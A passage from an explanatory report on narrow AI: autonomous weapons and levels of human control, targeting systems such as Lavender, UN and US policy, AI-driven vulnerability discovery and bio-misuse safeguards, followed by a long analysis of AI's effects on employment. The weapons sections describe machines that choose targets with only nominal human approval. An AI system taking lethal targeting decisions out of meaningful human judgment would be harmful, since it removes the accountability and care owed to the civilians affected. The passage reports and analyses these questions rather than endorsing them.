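Suppose r is 95% and f is 1%. On a stretch of front with ten military and ten civilian vehicles, 99% of the drone's targets are military. In a town with ten military vehicles and 1,000 civilian ones, the same drone targets about as many civilian vehicles as military ones. A test result from a firing range is therefore a poor guide to how the weapon would do in a city.

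### From remote control to full autonomy

| Step | What the machine does | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Remote control | Sends video and obeys the pilot | Everything |
| Terminal guidance | Flies the last stretch to a target the pilot marked | Which target to attack |
| AI-proposed targets | Finds and ranks possible targets | Whether to attack each one |
| Supervised autonomy | Picks targets and attacks them | Whether to stop it |
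| Full autonomy | Picks targets and attacks them | Where and when to launch it |

At the fourth step, unlike the third, no human judges the particular target. The Pentagon separates semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons at the same point. Under its definitions, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, and a weapon that selects its own is autonomous even if an operator can override it. Not everyone uses the terms this way, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes the lack of an agreed meaning as a critical gap.

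AI can also reduce the role of human judgment in strikes before it reaches human level. Suppose one operator approves strikes for 20 drones, and each drone finds a possible target every two minutes. The operator has six seconds for each decision, which is hardly enough time to notice that a truck is an ambulance. The machine then makes most of the choices, even though a human formally approves every strike.

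### What armies have used

The war in Ukraine has given armies a strong reason to automate the end of a drone's flight. Most attack drones there depend on a radio link, which jamming tends to cut just before impact. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that drones able to navigate by themselves hit their targets 70% to 80% of the time, compared with 10% to 20% for drones that a pilot steers all the way. At the midpoints of these ranges, an army needs about seven piloted drones for each hit, but only one or two that navigate by themselves. The figures come from Ukrainian sources, not controlled trials, but the use of drones that guide themselves at the end of their flight is well established.

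It is much harder to confirm that drones have chosen their own targets. The Ukrainian company Saker told *New Scientist* in 2023 that its Scout drone had done so on a small scale, but Saker sells the drone and so has an interest in making that claim. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service said that a Russian drone, the V2U, can search for and select targets by itself. Taking a captured drone apart can show that its computer is powerful enough to select targets, but not whether a person or the drone chose the target in any particular attack.

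The best-known case is from Libya. newstes.ru's *В ООН прервали переговоры о регулировании автономного оружия* (2021) describes a United Nations panel's report of March 2021 as an account of the first attack by autonomous drones. The panel named the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that it said could attack without a data link to its operator. The panel didn't establish that any Kargu-2 had attacked without a person choosing the target, and the manufacturer said an operator must always approve a strike. Manufacturers' claims can overstate or understate a weapon's autonomy, since one company may want to advertise it and another to deny it.

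In November 2026, even campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons claimed only a few cases of armed drones striking independently, and they said no army had deployed such drones widely, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

Armies are much more open about using AI that proposes targets to human commanders. Associated Press' *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that American technology companies helped Israel track targets during the wars in Gaza and Lebanon. The number of civilians killed soared, but that doesn't show how many died because of the software. The most detailed allegations appeared in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* in 2024. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers described a system called Lavender, which had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. They said that it was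 wrong about 10% of the time and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the target was a man.

If those numbers are right, the list included about 3,700 people who were not militants, and one officer could have approved the whole list in five working weeks. The Israeli army disputed the account, saying that the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts examined each target independently.

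The United States has used Anthropic's models on classified networks, including for operations in Iran. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, says the Pentagon insists that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. It also says the Pentagon is investigating a strike on a primary school beside a naval base in Minab, Iran, that killed an estimated 120 children, but it does not attribute the strike to AI.

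### Arguments for and against autonomous weapons

The simplest argument for using drones is that no crew dies when one is shot down. An autonomous drone also keeps working when the enemy jams its radio, and its operator can stay further from the front.

Machines might also make fewer mistakes, since they don't get tired or frightened or want revenge. Several targeting specialists told Bloomberg they hoped more automation would catch errors, for example by comparing a proposed target with public maps and prompting a person to look again if the two don't match. Such a check might flag a school next to a military base. This is a reason to put more AI into the third step of the table, and the check would work without letting the machine fire.

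There is little public evidence on whether autonomous weapons make fewer mistakes than soldiers. Waymo can compare its taxis with human drivers, but armies don't publish anything similar, and weapons also face enemies who try to fool them. Older automated weapons have made fatal errors. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries mistook a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 for enemy missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen.

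Opponents argue that nobody may be answerable for such deaths. A war crime generally requires intent or knowledge. A commander who launches a properly tested drone and has no reason to expect an error has probably committed no crime if it kills a family, and neither have its programmers. The International Committee of the Red Cross contrasts these weapons with a bullet, whose path a soldier can predict. In 2019 governments accepted the principle that humans must always be responsible for the use of weapons, and a state can owe reparations for what its forces do. But governments didn't specify which human is responsible, and a state's reparations don't put pressure on the officer who decides how carefully to test.

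Another worry is that AI weapons could spread widely. A drone costs far less than a fighter jet, and once someone has written the targeting software, copying it costs almost nothing. Even a government or militia unable to train a thousand pilots could launch a thousand drones.

Autonomous weapons might also make wars easier to start, since a government that risks fewer of its own soldiers faces less opposition at home. They might make wars harder to stop too, because two automated systems could respond to each other before anyone has worked out what is happening, whereas Stanislav Petrov had a few minutes to doubt the Soviet warning system. The argument that wars could escalate rapidly rests mostly on reasoning of this kind. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, worries that commanders under pressure will come to rely on machine recommendations. But in VOA's *US, China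 leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Liao acknowledges that there is still a lack of concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or widen a war.

### The 2015 letter against an arms race

In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute published a second open letter, separate from its research agenda. Thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed it, and so did Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. They called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control" and made several predictions:

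- Armies could deploy such weapons within years, not decades. This was about right, though armies still use them much less than weapons that people control.
- If one major power pressed ahead, a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable". This has largely come true. America, Russia, China and Israel are all developing military AI, and the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said in January 2026 that it would be a race for the foreseeable future.
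- Autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap enough for every significant military power to mass-produce. Cheap drones have spread this widely, to Sudan among other places, but most still have a pilot.
- They would reach the black market, terrorists, and warlords who wanted to kill a particular ethnic group. Armed groups do use drones, but there is no well-documented case of one using drones that chose their victims.

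The ban the signers wanted does not exist. They were right about the direction weapons would take but, so far, too pessimistic about who would have them.

### The United Nations talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that already restricts booby traps and blinding lasers. In October 2026, 163 states voted in a General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument on them. About 100 wanted binding rules soon. The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November and ended without agreement to negotiate a binding treaty.

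In the absence of a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, a group of government experts will spend two years developing an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said the path to a binding treaty was still open. Max Tegmark complained that states had agreed "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year".

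The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* lists the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules. Diplomats quoted in InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) said Russia's procedural objections also led to the cancellation of some formal sessions. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) reports that Ukraine, which depends heavily on drones, was among the countries that supported a new protocol or were open to one.

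Some campaigners would rather have willing states write a treaty elsewhere and then press the others to join. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*, written after the previous review conference also failed in 2021, notes that this largely worked for anti-personnel mines. That example is less encouraging now that five European countries bordering Russia have recently left the mine ban, which America and Russia never joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main producers might still discourage other countries from buying them.

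Part of the disagreement is about wording. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, 42 countries called for "meaningful human control" in September 2025. The Pentagon's phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is much more permissive.

### American policy

The United States does not prohibit autonomous weapons that kill (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2026). Its main policy on them, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that commanders can exercise appropriate judgment. A separate Congressional Research Service note (2026) explains that this doesn't require manual control or a person in the loop. Someone must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself. A weapon at the last step of the table can therefore comply.

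The directive also requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before the military develops and fields them. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed the review. The deputy secretary can waive most of the review in cases of "urgent military need", and Congress has since required notification of waivers.

President Trump's government is moving towards more autonomy. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which is the fourth step. The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight. On 5 June Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, and in September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent,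 2026) reports that the command's organisers want it operating by 1 October 2027.

The Pentagon doesn't always follow its own guidelines for responsible AI. Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, surveyed officials on ten military AI projects. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the guidelines, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to show how common this is. But the office in charge of teaching the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts, so the problem probably extends beyond the surveyed projects.

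Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to drop terms in its Pentagon contract that barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology wasn't yet reliable enough for such weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the company must allow any lawful use. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the company sued.

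Some senators want firmer rules. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would require ways to interrupt a weapon, records of how it selected its targets, and a database of failures and near misses. It would also forbid AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and that the office meant to test these weapons faced a proposed budget cut of two thirds.

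### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed military AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". No written statement from the talks contains that agreement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that China's account mentions keeping AI under human control but doesn't mention limits on military systems.

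Even if both governments honour Bessent's version, it would restrict very little. A general who ordered an offensive would count as the human involved in launching it, while every drone could still choose its own targets. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had reached a narrower but clearer understanding that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### Cyberattack and defence

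Breaking into computers is another narrow skill, and AI is improving at it quickly. Most break-ins depend on a vulnerability, a mistake in a program that lets an attacker do something its designers didn't intend. Researchers had recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*.

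Attackers exploited about 1.4% of the flaws, much the same share as before. Because there were twice as many flaws, the number exploited rose from fewer than 700 to roughly 1,400. The true numbers are probably higher, since some attacks go unnoticed.

Finding flaws has also become much faster than fixing them. In Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. That means about 4% were fixed. An AI system can search thousands of programs at once, but a maintainer, often a volunteer, has to confirm each flaw and write a repair that doesn't break anything else. Then every user has to install it.

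The backlog matters because an attacker needs only one way in. If a company leaves 50 flaws unrepaired, and each has an independent 1.4% chance of being one that attackers use somewhere, the chance that they use at least one is about 51%. This is not the chance that they attack that particular company.

For now, whether AI helps attackers or defenders probably depends mostly on how fast an organisation can make and install software repairs. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*. Customers whose computers update automatically are probably safer. A hospital with old equipment that it can't easily update is worse off, because a published repair also reveals the flaw to attackers.

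Defenders have one lasting advantage because a flaw they repair is gone for every attacker. If AI removed old flaws faster than programmers added new ones, software would become steadily safer. But AI also writes a lot of new code, so this isn't guaranteed.

### Biological misuse

An AI model can't do laboratory work without equipment or a person to help, but it could still be dangerous if it gave someone with harmful intentions some of the expertise that only specialists have had. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards to some of their models because they couldn't rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help making weapons.

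How much a model helps is uncertain. Practical laboratory skill is hard to learn from text, and nobody can ethically run the experiment that would settle the question. The same knowledge also helps people who develop vaccines and treatments. But defence is much slower in biology than in computing. A company can send a software fix to millions of machines overnight, while a new vaccine usually takes months or years to develop and then has to reach people one at a time.

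## What happens to jobs when AI matches only some skills?

Most jobs are mixtures of tasks, so AI with only some human skills will usually take over part of a job and leave the rest to a person. A bookkeeper whose software enters the invoices still has to call the client about a missing one. Whether the firm then needs fewer bookkeepers depends on its prices and how its customers respond to them.

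### How cheaper work can create jobs or destroy them

Economists who take a task-based view of work treat an occupation as a set of tasks. When AI takes over some of those tasks, each unit of output needs fewer human hours and becomes cheaper to produce. Customers may then buy more of it, which creates more work in the tasks that people still do. Businesses may also need people for new tasks, such as checking the AI's work.

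Suppose AI takes over 40% of the hours in an occupation at no cost, and prices fall to match. Each unit now needs 0.6 times as much human work and sells for 0.6 times the old price. Economists describe how strongly demand responds to price with a number called the elasticity, written here as e. Sales are multiplied by 0.6^(−e), so employment is multiplied by

0.6 × 0.6^(−e) = 0.6^(1−e)

If the elasticity of demand, e, is 0.5, employment falls about 23%. If e is 1, customers buy two thirds more, exactly enough to keep employment level. If e is 1.5, they buy more than twice as much and employment rises about 29%. Demand for tax returns probably has a low elasticity, because a household needs only one a year however cheap it gets. Demand for translation may have a higher one, since cost keeps most videos from getting subtitles in a second language.

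The formula assumes that wages are the only cost, that competition makes firms pass on the whole saving, and that pay and working hours don't change. It also assumes that elasticity stays the same however far the price falls, and that no new tasks appear. Relaxing either the cost or the competition assumption makes the result much worse for workers.

| Change in employment when AI takes 40% of hours | e = 0.5 | e = 1 | e = 1.5 |
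|---|---|---|---|
| Wages are the only cost, so prices fall 40% | −23% | 0% | +29% |
| Wages are half of the cost, so prices fall 20% | −33% | −25% | −16% |
| Firms keep the saving, so prices don't fall | −40% | −40% | −40% |

In the middle row, e would have to be about 2.3 to keep employment level.

New tasks help less than one might expect. If checking the AI's work uses up a quarter of the time saved, the 23% loss in the original example shrinks to 16%. But the 29% gain also shrinks, to 20%, because the checking makes the product more expensive.

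### Young workers in the United States

The most detailed American evidence comes from the records of ADP, which runs payroll for other companies. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford study, tracked 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. It divided occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to language models.

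Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15%. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

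Employment across all ages and occupations in the sample grew by about 6%, and even the most exposed group grew by about 4%. The damage to young workers hardly affects the total because they held less than 10% of the jobs. Of their jobs, 57% were in the two exposed groups, so the 21-point difference amounts to at most 1.2% of all employment.

Firms hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on what people ask Claude to do, which separate requests to do a whole task from requests for help with one. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly handed tasks over, but not in those where users mostly wanted help. The economists suggest that AI replaces textbook knowledge, which is most of what new graduates offer, more easily than know-how acquired on the job.

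Pay barely changed. David Autor and Neil Thompson theorize that the effect on pay depends on which tasks a machine takes over. If it takes over the easy ones, fewer people do the job and they earn more, but if it takes over the expert ones, more people can do the job and pay falls. These two effects may have cancelled out, or employers may be slow to change salaries. The records also leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in the highly paid occupations exposed to AI.

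### Did the firms that use AI cut the jobs?

If AI caused the fall in young people's employment, we would expect the firms that adopted AI to have cut the most. Denmark is a good place to test this because researchers there can link survey answers to official monthly records of each person's earnings and hours. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, all in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, journalists and office clerks. They then compared how earnings changed after ChatGPT's release for people who used chatbots at work and for similar people who did not.

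One study found that chatbots had no effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release, and could rule out an average effect larger than 2%. This was true even of people who used chatbots every day. Chatbots did change the work itself. Most users (85%) spent the time they saved on other tasks, and about 17% of users in workplaces that promoted chatbots had taken on entirely new tasks, compared with 8% elsewhere. Users were also more likely to change occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers', but they were too few to affect the average.

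Employment of young people in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, but workplaces that encouraged chatbots cut back no more than others. This is the strongest evidence against blaming AI for the fall. However, the records stop in December 2024, when agents could do far less than they can now. The comparison also misses jobs lost because of AI at firms that don't use it. An advertising agency without chatbots might lose clients to one that has them, or might stop recruiting juniors because it expects AI to do their work soon.

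A larger and more recent survey had results similar to the Danish study's. Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026) reports on a survey of more than 8,000 employers in 13 countries by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Among firms that use AI, 11% had cut staff in the past year and 39% had added staff. Among firms that don't, 12% had cut staff. Firms that adopt AI may have been doing better to begin with, so this doesn't prove that AI is harmless. Only a third of the AI users that cut staff said AI had played any part in the decision. Of that third, 47% said less experienced employees had suffered more, and 9% said more experienced employees had.

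### Call centres

Call centres are the clearest case of a whole industry shrinking as chatbots improved. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026), by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, puts employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. From 2009 until two years ago, the number of workers never fell year over year. It has now fallen year over year for eight quarters in a row, and the latest fall was the steepest.

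The decline began in rich countries. In middle-income countries, the number of call-centre jobs used to rise and fall with the number of other office jobs. After ChatGPT's release, other office jobs kept growing while call-centre jobs stalled or shrank, so a general slowdown is an unlikely explanation. The comparison can't separate the effect of chatbots from that of other changes in customer service, such as apps that let people rebook flights themselves.

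Half of the people who move on from call centres in these countries go to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Only 10.8% reach technical support, customer success or software and data jobs, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher.

Some economists expect cheaper service to create enough demand to save these jobs. Fortune (2026) cites research on an early AI tool that translated eBay listings and raised exports by 17.5%. Emma Harrington of the University of Virginia thinks AI could similarly make labour easier to trade across borders. A Brazilian who speaks no English, for example, might answer an American's complaint through live translation. That could move call-centre work to poorer countries even if the total amount of such work shrinks, but Revelio's figures for middle-income countries don't show this happening yet.

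### Missing jobs and announced layoffs

Estimates of job losses depend on whether they include jobs that were never created. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US. American white-collar employment is about 31.9 million, but it would be about 33.4 million if it had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. The researchers say the 1.5 million missing workers are "not being hired in the first place". White-collar employment has also fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

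The 1.5 million figure depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued. The gap is about 4.5% over seven years, so causes other than AI could explain all of it if they slowed white-collar job growth by about 0.65 percentage points a year after 2019. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it. They found firmer evidence in job advertisements. In industries that use AI widely, the share of advertisements for entry-level jobs was 3% to 8% below its recent average, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

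The investment bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 job cuts that American companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026). The count includes announced cuts that may not have happened, and it leaves out hiring freezes. A company may also prefer to blame AI when weak sales are the real reason. Another firm's monthly count of cuts attributed to AI fell from 38,579 in May to 1,265 in October, then rose to 20,992 in November. AI can't have changed that much in six months, so that count probably depends heavily on how a few large employers explain their layoffs.

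IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (2026) reports Goldman's estimate that replacing workers with AI takes about 25,000 jobs a month off American employment growth, while using AI to help workers do more adds about 9,000. Announced layoffs that employers blame on AI average about 5,000 a month. If the 25,000 and 5,000 figures are roughly right, these layoffs account for only about a fifth of the replacement, which fits the evidence that most of it happens through reduced hiring.

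Data centres also add jobs. Goldman estimates that American construction employment connected with them is 319,000 higher than the wider building trade would suggest, though nobody knows how long those jobs will last. A laid-off graphic designer can't easily become an electrician, so the gains and losses fall on different people.

American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, which is low by historical standards, although the number of jobs fell by 6,000 that month. A rate that low rules out mass unemployment caused by AI so far, but not harm to young people, because it counts only people who have no job and are looking for one. A graduate who stays at university because nobody is hiring isn't counted, and neither is one who takes a job in a café.

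### Interest rates, over-hiring or AI?

Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) notes that finance, information and professional services have been losing jobs since late 2022. AI can't have started the decline, because hardly any employer could have reorganised its work around chatbots by then. The American central bank had begun raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and higher rates discourage firms from hiring. Many companies had also recruited too many people during the pandemic.

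It is harder to explain why young people in AI-exposed occupations have done so much worse than other young people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the obvious alternative explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed. Young people's employment growth was 17.9 percentage points lower in the most exposed group.

| What the economists adjusted for | Remaining gap, in points |
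|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Working from home | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 |
| All three together | 8.0 |

Interest rates explain almost none of it, because the occupations they affect most, such as construction, are among the least exposed to AI. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), a separate note by the same economists, reached the same conclusion. But the measure of sensitivity to interest rates dates from before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss some of the effect on office jobs.

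The over-hiring explanation predicts that employment will fall until it returns to normal and then stop falling. Employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed ones during the pandemic and had lost that gain by November 2022. Since then it has fallen about 17 points further. Leaving out technology companies changes the result only slightly.

The adjustment for the share of workers with a degree is the hardest to interpret. The pandemic disrupted education, so recent graduates may be less well prepared, which would be another explanation for the gap. But if AI replaces what people learn at university, the damage should appear in graduates' occupations, and adjusting for degrees hides part of AI's effect. With all three adjustments, the gap is no longer statistically significant.

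ADP's records may also overstate the national gap, since they over-represent large firms and occupations exposed to AI. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in the ADP records but about 2 points, and possibly zero, in a large government survey. Researchers also disagree about the causes, and Lambert and Schindler found that remote work explains much of the pattern in data from online professional profiles. Tucker found a similar fall among young workers in government administrative records.

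Interest rates and over-hiring probably explain most of the general weakness in white-collar hiring. AI probably explains some of the extra fall among young people, since the gap is widest where people use AI to replace work and has kept growing since interest rates came down. But the national effect is likely to be well below 19%.

### What economists expect by 2050

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public to forecast how AI would affect the American economy. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents about eight hours on average. They forecast labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, which was 62.6% at the start of 2025. Unlike the unemployment rate, this measure reflects people who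 give up looking.

InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026) gives economists' median forecasts of labor force participation for three possible levels of AI ability by 2030.

| AI progress | What AI can do by 2030 | Chance economists gave it | Participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day | 38.6% | 59.2% |
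| Moderate | Nearly all freelance software jobs that take five days | 47.4% | 57.0% |
| Rapid | Most cognitive and physical tasks, better than people | 14.0% | 55.0% |

When the economists didn't have to assume any of these, they expected 61.0% in 2030 and 58.3% in 2050. Much of the decline comes from an ageing population and would happen without AI. To isolate AI's share, Karger and colleagues subtract the rapid forecast from the slow one, which gives 4.2 percentage points. That is roughly 11 million of the about 270 million people aged 16 and over, which they round to 10 million lost jobs.

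The economists are less certain than their median forecasts suggest. If AI progress is rapid, their combined forecasts give about a one-in-seven chance that fewer than 45% of adults will be in the labour force in 2050. The study found that experts disagree about long-run effects mostly because they expect the same AI to affect the economy differently, and less because they disagree about how AI will develop. Assuming rapid progress, the median economist expected the economy to be growing 3.5% a year by the late 2040s, and the median AI specialist expected 5.3%. Economists often pointed out that electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity.

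If AI progressed rapidly, the surveyed economists expected manual and industrial jobs to fall from 13% of the labour force to 8% by 2050, while office jobs stayed at about 20%. This is surprising because AI has so far advanced much faster in office work than in robotics, so the forecast would require robots to catch up. The economists may have been thinking of earlier waves of automation, which mostly replaced manual and routine work. The survey also displayed historical data beside the questions, which may have drawn answers towards the past. Few of the economists invited took part, and they answered before AI's biggest successes in mathematics.

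Other forecasts range widely. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects net losses below 2% to 4% of jobs over the next five years. Goldman forecasts that AI will displace about 9% of American workers over a decade, and faster if there is a recession, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Labor Disruption* (2026). Displaced workers may find other jobs, so Goldman's figure isn't directly comparable to Amodei's unemployment forecast, which runs to 2030.

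### Workers and horses

Even the rapid scenario leaves some work for people. Full automation of labor (FAOL) would leave none, though its median date in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey was 2098. The task model doesn't extend to full automation. With e at 1.5, AI that did 99% of the hours in an occupation would multiply employment tenfold, because demand would grow a thousandfold and each unit would still need 1% of the original human work. No real market would grow that much. But if AI did 100% of the hours, no human work would be left, however much demand grew.

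In *Life 3.0*, Max Tegmark imagines two horses discussing the motor car in 1900. When one worries about losing its job, the other replies that horses have always found new work, such as pulling carriages after steam engines replaced them at another task. But the US horse population fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. Tegmark argues that people found new jobs after earlier inventions because those machines replaced muscle but not mental work. This may not continue once machines can do mental work too.

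Economists often reply with comparative advantage, which explains why a country gains from trade even if its partner is better at making everything. Noah Smith applied it to AI in 2024. Suppose an hour of computing can either write software worth $100 or teach ten lessons, and a human tutor can teach one lesson an hour. The computer teaches ten times as fast, but each lesson costs $10 in unwritten software, so a school will hire the tutor for anything less than $10 an hour. People will have work as long as computing is scarce and can be used for something more valuable.

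The argument correctly shows that people could still earn some wage, but not that they could live on it. If companies keep building data centres until an hour of computing earns no more than it costs, say $2, a lesson by computer costs 20 cents. The tutor can then earn at most 20 cents an hour. Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch AI, argued in 2025 that machines able to do all human work could push wages below what people need to live on. Horses also had a comparative advantage, but they disappeared from farms and streets because their work came to be worth less than their feed and stabling.

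Smith's reply depends on computing staying scarce, and limits on energy or chips could keep it scarce. Those limits could also hurt people, because data centres and households would compete for electricity. Some work may also be safe because customers want a person to do it. They may prefer a human priest, nurse or football player even if a machine is better and cheaper. Nobody knows how many jobs such preferences could support.

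Unlike horses, people can also own machines and vote. Karger and colleagues describe a model by the economist Anton Korinek in which AGI raises productivity by more than 18% a year and wages collapse unless governments redistribute the gains. Such an economy would produce plenty of income, but whether people could live on it would depend on who owned the machines and how governments taxed them.

In their survey, 71.8% of economists favoured retraining displaced workers, 37.4% favoured a universal basic income and 13.7% favoured a government job guarantee, compared with 57.1% of the public for the job guarantee. The question didn't ask people to assume any particular level of AI. Retraining makes sense while machines still do some jobs badly, because a former call-centre worker can learn one of those. It would do little for workers if a machine could do every job they might learn, at 20 cents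 an hour.
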